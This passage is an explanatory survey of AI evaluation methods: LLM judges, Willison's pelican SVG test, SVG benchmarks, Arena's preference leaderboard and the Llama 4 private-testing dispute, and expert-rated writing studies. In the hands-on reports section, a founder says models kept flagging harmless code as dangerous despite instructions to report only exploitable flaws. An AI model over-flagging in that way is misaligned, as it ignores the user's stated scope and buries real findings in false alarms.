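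Without an answer key, the user needs another grader, and its mistakes limit what extra tries can achieve. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the user picks at random from the answers it accepts. With p = 0.2, each try has an 18% chance of producing an accepted right answer and an 8% chance of producing an accepted wrong one, so about 69% of accepted answers are right. After ten tries, the user ends up with a right answer about 66% of the time, compared with 89% with a perfect judge, and more tries cannot raise this above 69%. Accepted answers are less reliable on harder questions, where a model most needs several tries. With p = 0.02, only about 16% of them are right.

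### What "82%" means in *The Capability Frontier*

The full title of the paper by Fowler and colleagues states that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops ways to route each question to a suitable model. They tested 21 models, mostly from 2025, on 16 benchmarks in coding, reasoning, medicine and other fields. For each benchmark, they compared the best single model with several ideal ways of combining all 21.

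In one comparison, a perfect router sent each question to the model known in advance to have the best chance of answering it correctly. This cut the error rate by an average of 54%, and could also match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. The researchers corrected these estimates for luck, since a model that happens to do well in ten tries looks better than it is.

The 82% comes from a much more generous comparison. All 21 models answer each question ten times, and a perfect judge, assumed to be free, picks a right answer if any of the 210 is right. This extends the formula for repeated tries to many models. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, a gain of about 13 points. The title's 82%, which matches the starting accuracy only by coincidence, is the average reduction in errors across the 16 benchmarks. This measure gives great weight to small gains near the top of the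 scale. A rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on a Python test counts as a 100% reduction, while a rise from 35.8% to 77.5% on BigCodeBench, a harder coding test, counts as only 65%.

The paper's abstract describes the comparison as being at matched cost, but in its results the average cost rises from $0.17 for the best single model to $9.34 for all the tries, about 55 times as much. Fowler and colleagues believe that a more efficient method, such as stopping at the first right answer, would be much cheaper, but it would still require a judge that can recognise a right answer.

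The study acknowledges that real judges make mistakes and cost money, which would reduce the gains. On multiple-choice tests, a perfect judge makes the result almost meaningless. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so a program that guesses at random has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. The best single model in the study also scored 94%, with one answer per question and no judge.

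## A pelican riding a bicycle: an informal test of drawing in code

Since 2024, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison has given each new model the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and published the picture with a few comments. His test has become one of the best known in AI. Someone has to look at the drawings because they have no answer key, whereas a program can check whether a model finished a level of ARC-AGI-3 or chose the right option on GPQA Diamond.

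### Drawing by writing code

An SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file stores a picture as text, so a language model can write one as it writes other code. The file lists shapes with their positions and colours, whereas a photograph file records the colour of every dot. A web browser can draw the shapes at any size, and designers use the format for icons and diagrams.

Willison (2026) reproduces some of the code that GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote for a pelican's pouch. The code begins "M42,-58 Q43,-50 48,-42". The M puts an imaginary pen 42 units to the right of a reference point and 58 units above it. (Vertical positions count downwards in SVG, so a minus sign means up.) The Q draws a curve from there to the point 48,−42, bending towards 43,−50. Two more curves continue along the bottom of the pouch and up the other side, and an almost level straight line closes the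 shape at the top.

In Willison's test, the model normally gets one prompt and never sees the picture it draws. It has to work out from the numbers whether the legs reach the pedals and which shapes hide which. Willison's *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026), a running collection of his posts, quotes the reasoning of Claude Opus 5.5 on this task. The model checked that a shin was about 95.2 units long, traced a leg from hip to knee to ankle, and confirmed that the far leg passed behind the frame. At its highest effort setting, it twice used up its limit of 128,000 output tokens on such planning and produced no picture, at a cost of $2.56 each time.

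GLM-5.1 drew an excellent still picture, but it also animated the drawing, and the animation cancelled the instruction that put the pelican on the bicycle. The bird ended up in the top left corner, a mistake that anyone looking at the screen would have noticed. When Willison told the model that the pelican had moved off the screen, it found the cause and fixed it.

### From joke to rough guide and back

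Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, chose a pelican riding a bicycle because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG file of one existed for models to have learned from. He tried 16 models that October. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle, and the pelican as a grey oval with a circle for a head.

Willison has no rubric, but he repeatedly comments on whether the bicycle frame is the right shape, whether the feet touch the pedals with one leg on each side of the frame, and whether the bird has a proper bill and pouch. In November 2025 he still found even the best models' pelicans "laughably awful". His favourite, from GPT-5, had all the right bicycle parts and a bird that was clearly pedalling.

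The test began as a joke about how hard it is to compare models. But for about a year, better models tended to draw better pelicans, Willison (2026) writes in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*. By July 2026 he considered that connection "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he did not think it was as capable as Fable. In April, a model small enough to run on his laptop had already beaten Claude Opus 4.7 on the test. In November, Willison (2026) found the pelicans from Meta's Muse Ember about as good as those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much per token.

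He still finds the test useful for comparing models from one company, or one model at several effort settings. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, every pelican it drew, even at low effort, looked better to him than the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol. More effort often improves the drawing too, but with Muse Ember, the quality did not follow the effort setting.

The best models now get almost everything in this drawing right. Willison (2026) describes an 89-cent drawing by GPT-6.2 Astra with a good bicycle, a good pelican and both feet on the correct sides of the frame. In November 2026 he began using a harder prompt, for a 3D animation of the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York on real map data. On this prompt he preferred Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to GPT-6.2 Astra. Informal tests can become too easy for the best models, just as formal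 benchmarks can, but one person can replace an informal test in a few minutes.

Even at its best, the pelican test relied on a very small sample. Willison usually shows one drawing per model and setting, and he knows which model made it. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can use tools reliably through a long conversation, which he considers the most important ability in today's models.

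### Did laboratories train for it?

Laboratories may be tempted to train for a test this famous. Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a laboratory that did so would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and much worse results would reveal the training. He also pointed out that models' pelicans were too bad to suggest successful cheating, and quoted an OpenAI employee who denied that the company optimised for SVG art. He said his long-term plan was to trick several laboratories into spending vast resources on cheating until he got a great pelican.

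The drawings are now good, so their poor quality can no longer be used to argue that labs don't train models for the test. Models also recognise the prompt. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 began its reasoning by identifying it as the classic pelican test. A model trained on web pages about the test would be expected to recognise it, so this doesn't show that anyone trained the model to draw the picture. Willison responded by also asking for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

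Castillo (2026) had by then tried the animal-and-vehicle check on a larger scale in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). He gave each of the 48 prompts three times to seven models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, for a total of 1,008 drawings. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each drawing from 1 to 5. The drawing's score was the average of the three ratings.

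Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low rankings are weak evidence against cheating, because a model trained on a hard subject could still draw it worse than an easy one. A bicycle has many parts that must join up correctly, and the judge found a part missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures.

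Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that splits each score into parts:

score = L + D + P + B + X + error

L is the laboratory's general level and D is the difficulty of the combination. P is the laboratory's extra skill with pelicans, B is its extra skill with bicycles, and X is any further boost on the pelican riding a bicycle. P applies only to pictures with a pelican, B only to pictures with a bicycle, and X only to pictures with both.

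Suppose the average laboratory scores 3.0 on Willison's prompt, and one laboratory usually draws 0.4 points better than average. Its expected score is 3.4. If it scores 4.2 instead, 0.8 points higher than expected, and its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles are no better than expected, that would suggest it had trained on the prompt.

Nothing like this turned up. The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. The largest boost on the exact combination was +0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.27 points higher than expected on bicycles (p = 0.022), which was the only one of the 21 effects (three for each of seven laboratories) with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

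With 21 tests at a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about one such result on average (21 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.002. The p-value of the Gemini result is well above that.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination had every drawing facing the same way. But 81% of all bicycle pictures and 78% of all pelican pictures also faced right, as did 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters. If each drawing had a 90% chance of facing right, all 21 would do so about 11% of the time. Props also recurred with other animals. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

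The experiment rules out only blatant cheating, because the margins of error averaged about ±0.6 points on a five-point scale and a modest boost could easily go unnoticed. All the scores came from one LLM judge, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same picture the same score twice. A bias toward one company's style matters less, because it would raise that company's scores across the whole grid and be counted in L.

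The regression also can't detect training on the pelican if all seven laboratories did it equally. It measures P, B and X against the average laboratory, so the shared gain would appear in D, and the pelican would look like an easier subject. Only the low raw ranking is evidence against this.

Castillo's method also cannot detect training on SVG drawing in general, which would raise L. Google is the only company Willison knows has invested in this, and he suspects that Gemini may be optimised for drawing any animal on any vehicle. Such training makes a model better at drawing, which is fine for someone who needs icons, but it makes pelicans a less reliable guide to the model's other abilities. It could partly explain why the quality of the pelicans no longer tracks models' overall ability as it once did, though there is no direct evidence either way for GLM-5.2.

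### Formal benchmarks of generated graphics

Researchers have built larger tests of SVG drawing, with hundreds of prompts and fixed scoring rules. To score so many pictures cheaply, they often use measures designed for photographs. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, estimates how well a picture matches its description. An aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find it. *SVGenius* (2025) reports both, and a third score that predicts human preference. On its easy drawing tasks, a system built on the very old GPT-2 XL gets an aesthetic score of 3.63, and the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 gets 3.61. The preference score does separate them, with 16.8 for the GPT-2 XL system and 20.4 for DeepSeek-R1.

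In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures match human opinion by collecting human ratings of 900 drawings, 300 each from Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller Qwen models. They compared the ratings with three automatic scores, including one from an LLM judge that could see the picture and followed a rubric. The correlation in the table is 1 when two scores put all the drawings in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The last column covers pairs of drawings made from the same prompt, excluding ties, and is calculated from the agreement statistic in the paper.

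| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings | Pairs in the same order as people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with rubric | 0.79 | 88% |
| Aesthetic score | 0.61 | 77% |
| CLIP | 0.55 | 76% |

The rubric clearly does best, but the comparisons were fairly easy because the three models differed so much in ability. Two leading models that both draw decent pelicans are harder to tell apart.

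Training a model to score well on a rubric can also make the rubric less trustworthy. Ran and colleagues trained a small model on rubric scores and then asked people to compare its drawings with those of other systems. The trained model's rubric score for illustrations was 0.69, against 0.65 for Qwen3-32B and 0.61 for VectorFusion, a slower method that adjusts each picture step by step. Leaving out ties, people preferred the trained model to Qwen3-32B 66% of the time but to VectorFusion only 53% of the time, even though VectorFusion had the lower rubric score. VectorFusion had the highest CLIP score of all the systems.

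General-purpose models are poor judges of the geometry that Willison looks for. In *SVGEval*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people rate 500 drawings from 1 to 5 on beauty, match to the prompt, layout and the soundness of the shapes. Twelve general-purpose models then rated the same drawings, given both the picture and its code. Their errors tended to be largest on layout and shapes. Their ratings fell within one point of the human score between 42% and 67% of the time.

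That is worse than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues chose drawings whose human scores were fairly evenly spread. With a perfectly even spread, a judge that gave every drawing a 3 would be within one point of the human score 60% of the time, and only two of the twelve models beat that. The same judge would be off by 1.2 points on average, and nine models beat that. These two results are hard to reconcile. For GPT-5, both can be true only if it was off by exactly one point in at most 6% of its ratings, which is implausible on a five-point scale. One of the two measures may contain a mistake.

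A smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained specifically for this task came within one point 72% of the time. A version trained on only the code, without the pictures, did so 58% of the time. Judging a drawing from its code alone is evidently hard, and a model in Willison's test also has to draw without seeing the picture.

Other projects rely on human viewers, which avoids these errors but introduces others. For *SVGen* (2025), 15 interface designers and 15 web engineers ranked icons without knowing which model had made them. The project's own model averaged 9.88 out of 10 for visual quality, compared with 6.24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These points came from rankings, so 9.88 shows that its icons nearly always came first but doesn't measure how good they were. In *VFIG* (2026), people compared pairs of attempts to redraw a scientific figure as SVG, and Gemini 3 Pro came first. All five judges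 were co-authors of the paper, and their own model was among those compared. Because the task supplies a picture to copy, it also tests accuracy more than invention.

*SVGauge* (2025) collected human scores for the drawings that about eight models made from each of 333 prompts. It also recorded how often a model returned no SVG code, broken code or a completely white image. Those failures matter less now. Castillo's experiment a year later needed only 11 extra attempts to get 1,008 valid pictures.

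These benchmarks use larger samples than Willison's single prompt, and some use blind judging. But they are slow to make. Ran and colleagues collected drawings from models that have since been overtaken, while Willison often publishes a pelican on the day a model comes out.

### How far to trust hands-on reports

Willison's posts are part of a larger body of evidence from experienced users who try new models on their own work and describe what happened. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that the model comes close to matching human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but has gaps that are getting harder to describe.

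Mollick asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before cities asked for bids. For the first issue, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick, who regularly evaluates business plans, would have been impressed to get this work from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped before the launch, so his judgement covers only the plan, not the model's ability to run a company.

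Mollick also asked the model for an engaging website based on a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. After he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells, and he had to give more feedback before he got a site he liked. He and other AI systems found no major errors in the finished work. Each correction took the model minutes, but Mollick had to point out the problems. He isn't sure whether they came from the model's taste or his own instructions.

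A benchmark score would probably have missed that failure, because the joyless version would have passed a checklist of facts. Hands-on reports are most useful for describing kinds of error that nobody had thought to test for, but they are much weaker as measurements. Mollick chose the tasks, knew which model he was using and did not give the same tasks to a competing model. His report can show that Fable 5.2 is capable of such work, but not how often it succeeds or how far it is ahead of other models.

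Such reports can also be negative. In early 2025, a founder of a start-up that used language models to find security flaws in large software projects complained that recent progress felt mostly illusory. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had brought a large improvement in 2024 and its next two updates had brought small ones. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, had made a significant difference, even though public benchmark scores kept rising. Founders of other AI companies told him similar stories.

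This was better evidence than a casual impression, because the company had its own private benchmark and stood to gain from better models. The founder also said that the models kept flagging harmless code as dangerous, even when told to report only flaws that attackers could exploit in live products. He thought they had learned to sound clever in conversation. But the company had tested each new model inside one product, with a setup built around earlier models, and a reasoning model may need a different setup to do well. So the founder went too far when he concluded that models had barely improved in general usefulness.

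The situation in security was very different a year later. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described the pressure that a flood of credible, AI-assisted security reports was putting on the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

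The founder may still have been right about the models he had tried. The surge came after more than a year of new models and better tools for running them, and the number of flaws found also depends on how many people are looking. But the surge does show that a hands-on report can go out of date quickly, so treating one as a forecast is risky. Running the start-up's private benchmark on 2026 models would give a cleaner comparison.

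## Public voting between models: what a preference shows

A hands-on report depends on one person, who usually knows which model they are using. On the website Arena, by contrast, anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. In June 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

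### From a vote to a rating

On Arena, a user types a prompt, reads two answers, and picks one or declares a tie. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after this choice, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Votes cast after the names appear don't affect the ranking, and Arena's *FAQ* says that votes between models the user chose by name don't either. Arena also removes votes where an answer gave away the model's identity and, since September 2025, votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

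Votes can be biased even when the models are anonymous. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in those votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates and corrects for both effects.

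A model's share of votes won would be a poor rating, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

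Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If A leads B by 70 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.175), or about 0.67, and A wins 1/1.67 of the votes, which is 60%. If B also leads a third model, C, by 70 points, then A leads C by 140 and should win about 69% of votes against it, even if no voter has compared the two. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once.

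On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. The table lists ratings from Arena (2026) and adds the share of votes that the formula predicts Gemini 4 Carbon would win against each model.

| Model | Rating | Predicted share for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) | 1,527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 51% |
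| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 53% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78% |

The top models win only slim majorities of votes against each other. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a very small model, should win more than a fifth of its votes against the leader. One likely reason is that both models can answer many everyday prompts well, so taste or chance decides the vote. When Arena built a filter for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts passed it. A third of the votes on the text board concern software and IT services, so the voters are not a cross-section of the public.

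Ratings based on few votes are also very uncertain. In one December 2025 view of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a Baidu model ranked first with 1,503 points after 179 votes. Its margin of error was 47 points either way, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

### Length, formatting and facts

Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold text, which gives developers an easy way to gain points. Arena's correction for style adds a term to the gap between the two ratings. In simplified form:

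gap = R_A − R_B + b × (x_A − x_B)

Here x measures a style feature of each answer, such as its length, and b is the advantage the feature gives across all votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a rating gap of 70 points, but A's answers are usually 200 words longer. If every extra 100 words adds 20 points for either model, length accounts for 40 of the 70 points. The corrected ratings differ by 30 points, so A would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

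The correction can go too far, because some long answers win by including more useful detail, which the formula does not distinguish from padding. Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong, since clear formatting and good prose help the reader. In August 2025, it found that style influenced votes differently when models searched the web, and it stopped applying the correction by default on its search leaderboard.

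Factual errors are a more serious problem, because few voters will look up every claim before choosing. In July 2026, Arena extracted over 2 million checkable claims from answers on its text and search boards and had AI search agents estimate whether each was true. The agents rated 87% of the text-board claims as true, and the average text-board answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in bad answers, which would make the share smaller.

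Preference and accuracy were only weakly related. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. This may help explain why no OpenAI model was among the top 15 on the text board in November, even though GPT-6 Astra had joined the board in September.

Readers can now choose a ranking in which accuracy counts for 25%, but this ranking is not the default. A model that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful opponent and beats an untruthful one, so a ranking based on accuracy alone would reward evasive answers. The human votes counteract that, because people rarely prefer an answer that tells them nothing.

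### Voting on something that runs

A voter can read a whole chat answer but may never open some parts of a web page. Arena's first leaderboard for web development showed voters two generated apps side by side. Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, pointed out that it specifically tested the use of React, TypeScript and Tailwind. Apps with errors still went to voters, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so a model could lose votes for a broken page.

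*BigCodeArena* (2025) argues that running the app matters because people often misjudge code they have only read. The project lets voters run and edit the code they compare. Arena rebuilt its own system in late 2025. The new version gives voters a live preview and the source code, and asks them to consider whether the app works, is easy to use and matches the request, and how it looks. The company started a new leaderboard because votes collected under the old conditions would not be comparable.

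One of its sample prompts asks for a text editor with a dark mode. A voter can switch the colours, type a few lines and see which editor feels better, but is unlikely to discover that one editor loses its files after a week or that a stranger could read them. Since July 2026, users have also been able to build and compare apps with databases and working back ends, which have many more parts that a voter doesn't see.

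Voters also respond to how well something works, not only to how it looks. In November 2026, Arena reported an experiment in which an AI agent tested apps by clicking through them. Training a model on that agent's verdicts alone raised the model's rating by 50 points, enough to win 57% of votes against the version before training. *Computer Agent Arena* applied voting to agents that operate a computer and collected 2,201 votes on 12 of them. Correctness influenced voters' preferences most, and some rankings reversed those on fixed benchmarks.

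Voting on web development also separates some models more clearly than voting on chat does. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 1,654 points on the web development board and GLM-5.2 had 1,593 (Arena, 2026). That 61-point gap corresponds to Claude Fable 5 winning 59% of votes between the two, and is nearly twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on the November text board.

When comparing images, voters see the whole product, though a professional designer might apply different standards. Design Arena, a separate site, has each user compare four designs in five votes. The first two votes each compare one pair of designs. A vote between the two winners then decides first place, and a vote between the two losers decides last place. The fifth vote decides which of the remaining two designs comes second.

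Votes can also be used to train models. Arena trained image models on 5 million votes and on scores from written rubrics, and one of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. A gain on the measure used for training is weak evidence of better pictures, as it was for the drawing model that Ran and colleagues trained on rubric scores. Showing the pictures to designers who had never used the site would be a better check.

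Arena has trained a model to predict votes so that it can give a new system a provisional rating within an hour. For models released after the training data ended, the predicted and real rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Arena says that live voting cannot distinguish models less than five points apart. Because the predictor is trained to match votes, its ratings also miss whatever the voters overlooked.

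*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance in sustained work with real consequences. This is a good argument against the text leaderboard, but Arena's newer leaderboard for agents also uses signs such as whether people download the finished files, complain or ask for another attempt.

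Those signs also need careful scoring. Until September 2026, Arena based one score on whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. This gave careless models many chances to do well, while models that made no mistakes earned nothing. Arena then changed the rule to count every turn it could judge.

### Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena that it had tuned to please human voters and that differed from the version people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the site expected (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published over 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version and promised to change its policy.

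Voters seem to have liked the tuned version much more than the downloadable one. The tuned version is ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a sample ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank* based on votes released in July 2025. On the text board of November 2026, the downloadable version is 260th and Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st. Part of that difference may come from the correction for style, which the sample ranking leaves out.

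Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before Llama 4's release. Arena let some companies test many versions under codenames and publish only the result they chose. The researchers analysed 2 million battles and 243 models, and used simulations and their own test submissions to show that this selective publication inflates ratings.

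If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. The December 2025 board implies roughly that standard deviation after 1,100 votes. On the November 2026 text board, 20 points separate first place from fifth.

Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that new votes soon remove the bias. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, its score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release. Fresh votes do correct for luck, but slowly if Arena pools them with the old ones. With 2,000 votes from before release pooled with 2,000 from after, about half of the original bias would remain.

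Fresh votes do not remove another advantage of private testing. The 27 variants may differ in how much voters like them, and a company that can try them all will find the one best suited to the site. That variant's high rating is then an accurate measure of preference on Arena, but weaker evidence that the model is better for other purposes. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address this incentive. The Decoder reports that Arena disputed that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage.

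Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. On some days, up to 34% of battles involved a model from one of the two large companies, about ten times the highest figure for the research institute Allen AI. More battles give a company more real prompts to learn from. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. This is strong evidence that the data helps with Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how much any company's public rating gained.

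The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notice, though it listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort Bradley–Terry ratings, which assume that the chance of one model beating another stays fixed. If users ask harder questions this year than last, a model retired last year keeps a rating based on the easier ones.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared unusually rarely. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and by June 2026 its annualized revenue was $100 million.

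Arena has since started labeling early scores as preliminary, published its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards, and begun reweighting votes to treat models with fewer battles fairly. It has not adopted the researchers' first recommendation, to publish the score of every variant a company submits. According to its *FAQ*, a codenamed model still reaches the public board only if the company decides to release it. A new model's rating therefore doesn't show how many other variants it beat in private.

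### GPT-4.5 and the question of taste

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and promoted it for qualities that benchmarks rarely score, including more natural conversation and better aesthetic judgement. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had left OpenAI, posted five pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on X and asked people which they preferred. They chose GPT-4's answer in four of the five pairs.

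Five prompts are too few to settle much. If each prompt were a coin toss between the two models, GPT-4.5 would lose at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Arena's much larger vote favors GPT-4.5 instead, ranking it 96th on the November 2026 board and the original GPT-4 307th.

It is less clear whether voters noticed the particular improvements OpenAI described. GPT-4.5 ranks only five places above a version of GPT-4o from the following month, a cheaper model that OpenAI did not present as a major improvement in taste. But it also ranks above GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at their high reasoning settings, which are 113th and 108th. That would fit with GPT-4.5 having an appealing manner that reasoning tests don't measure.

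The voting result would also fit other explanations. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, so Arena users probably never compared the two directly, and the comparison relies on votes involving other models. Votes also don't include reasons, so someone may have chosen GPT-4.5 for its tone, its facts or its brevity. To test the claim about taste, OpenAI could have asked people, including trained writers, to compare answers with the same content but different wording. Trained writers would matter because experts and lay readers can disagree about prose.

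### Rating answers against an expert's

Another way to use human judges is to give them a standard. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had experts write a reference answer to each of 62 questions on subjects from mathematics to professional knowledge. Then 47 people rated the answers of ten AI systems from 1 to 5 for how faithfully they matched the reference, which produced 29,140 ratings. The study converts each rating to a deviation:

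deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

A rating of 5 counts as a deviation of 0%, and a rating of 1 as 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average deviation of 47.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%, too close for the study to tell apart. The other eight systems were much higher, between 77.6% and 80.5%, and were also too close to tell apart from one another.

Arena ranks these models quite differently. On its November 2026 text board, Grok 4.1 is 69th, a little above Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick is 260th. Measured against the references, Grok was far behind Claude and slightly behind Llama. Aledhari and colleagues argue that preference votes reward fluency and formatting, while their method measures whether an answer preserves expert content.

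Their method also has a serious weakness. They acknowledge that a correct answer may get a low rating if it differs from the reference. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had a deviation of 79.6% on mathematics, which corresponds to an average rating of about 1.8. A leading model is unlikely to have got most of these questions badly wrong, so the raters were probably marking down correct answers that used a different method or chose different details.

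The blinding was also weaker than on Arena. Each participant pasted the questions into all ten systems and saved the answers, then rated them later with the names hidden. People who use these systems every day might well recognise an answer they had collected themselves, or at least its style. Software that compared the texts found almost no difference between the two groups. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT was 33.5 points in the human ratings but only 1.2 points in the automatic ones. Aledhari and colleagues take this as a sign that people perceive a quality the software doesn't detect. That is possible, since such software is crude, but the result would look the same if the raters had responded to something other than the content.

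Several reference answers per question would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of reference. Having different people collect and rate the answers would deal with the recognition problem. Aledhari and colleagues also propose having voters and raters judge answers to the same questions, which would show whether they disagree about the same answers.

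## Fiction judged by trained writers and by ordinary readers

Trained writers may want different things from fiction than the general public does. Until recently, experts rated models' fiction poorly. *StoryAlign* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models' stories were three to ten times less likely than professionals' to pass an expert evaluation. Two linked papers have since compared models' fiction with trained writers', using both experts and ordinary readers as judges. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the experiment and interviews with the writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analyses the comparisons in more statistical detail. The first version of that paper, covered in The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors’ writing styles*, had 131 lay judges. A November 2026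 revision has 516.

### Two ways to prepare a model

The researchers worked with five doctoral students of English literature to choose 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang. For each author, they took a passage and described what happens in it. Participants received this description, 20 other excerpts from the author's work and notes on the author's style. They had to write 200 to 450 words about the same events in that style.

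The human participants were 28 writers, 27 of them from American graduate (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They wrote 150 passages, three imitating each of 50 authors. They could choose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per passage.

Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions, and each wrote one passage per author. This method is called prompting, and it gives the model examples without changing the model itself. For 30 living authors, the researchers also used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised set of material. They bought the authors' books, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the events in each one. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn each description back into the author's own words, so that it could turn a new description into prose in that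 author's style. They left the passage used in the test out of the training material. The median cost was $81 per author.

Judges read two unlabeled passages, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also read the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, and none judged their own work. Five lay judges, all college-educated and born in the United States or Britain, also judged each pair. The majority decided in each group.

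### How fine-tuning changed the results

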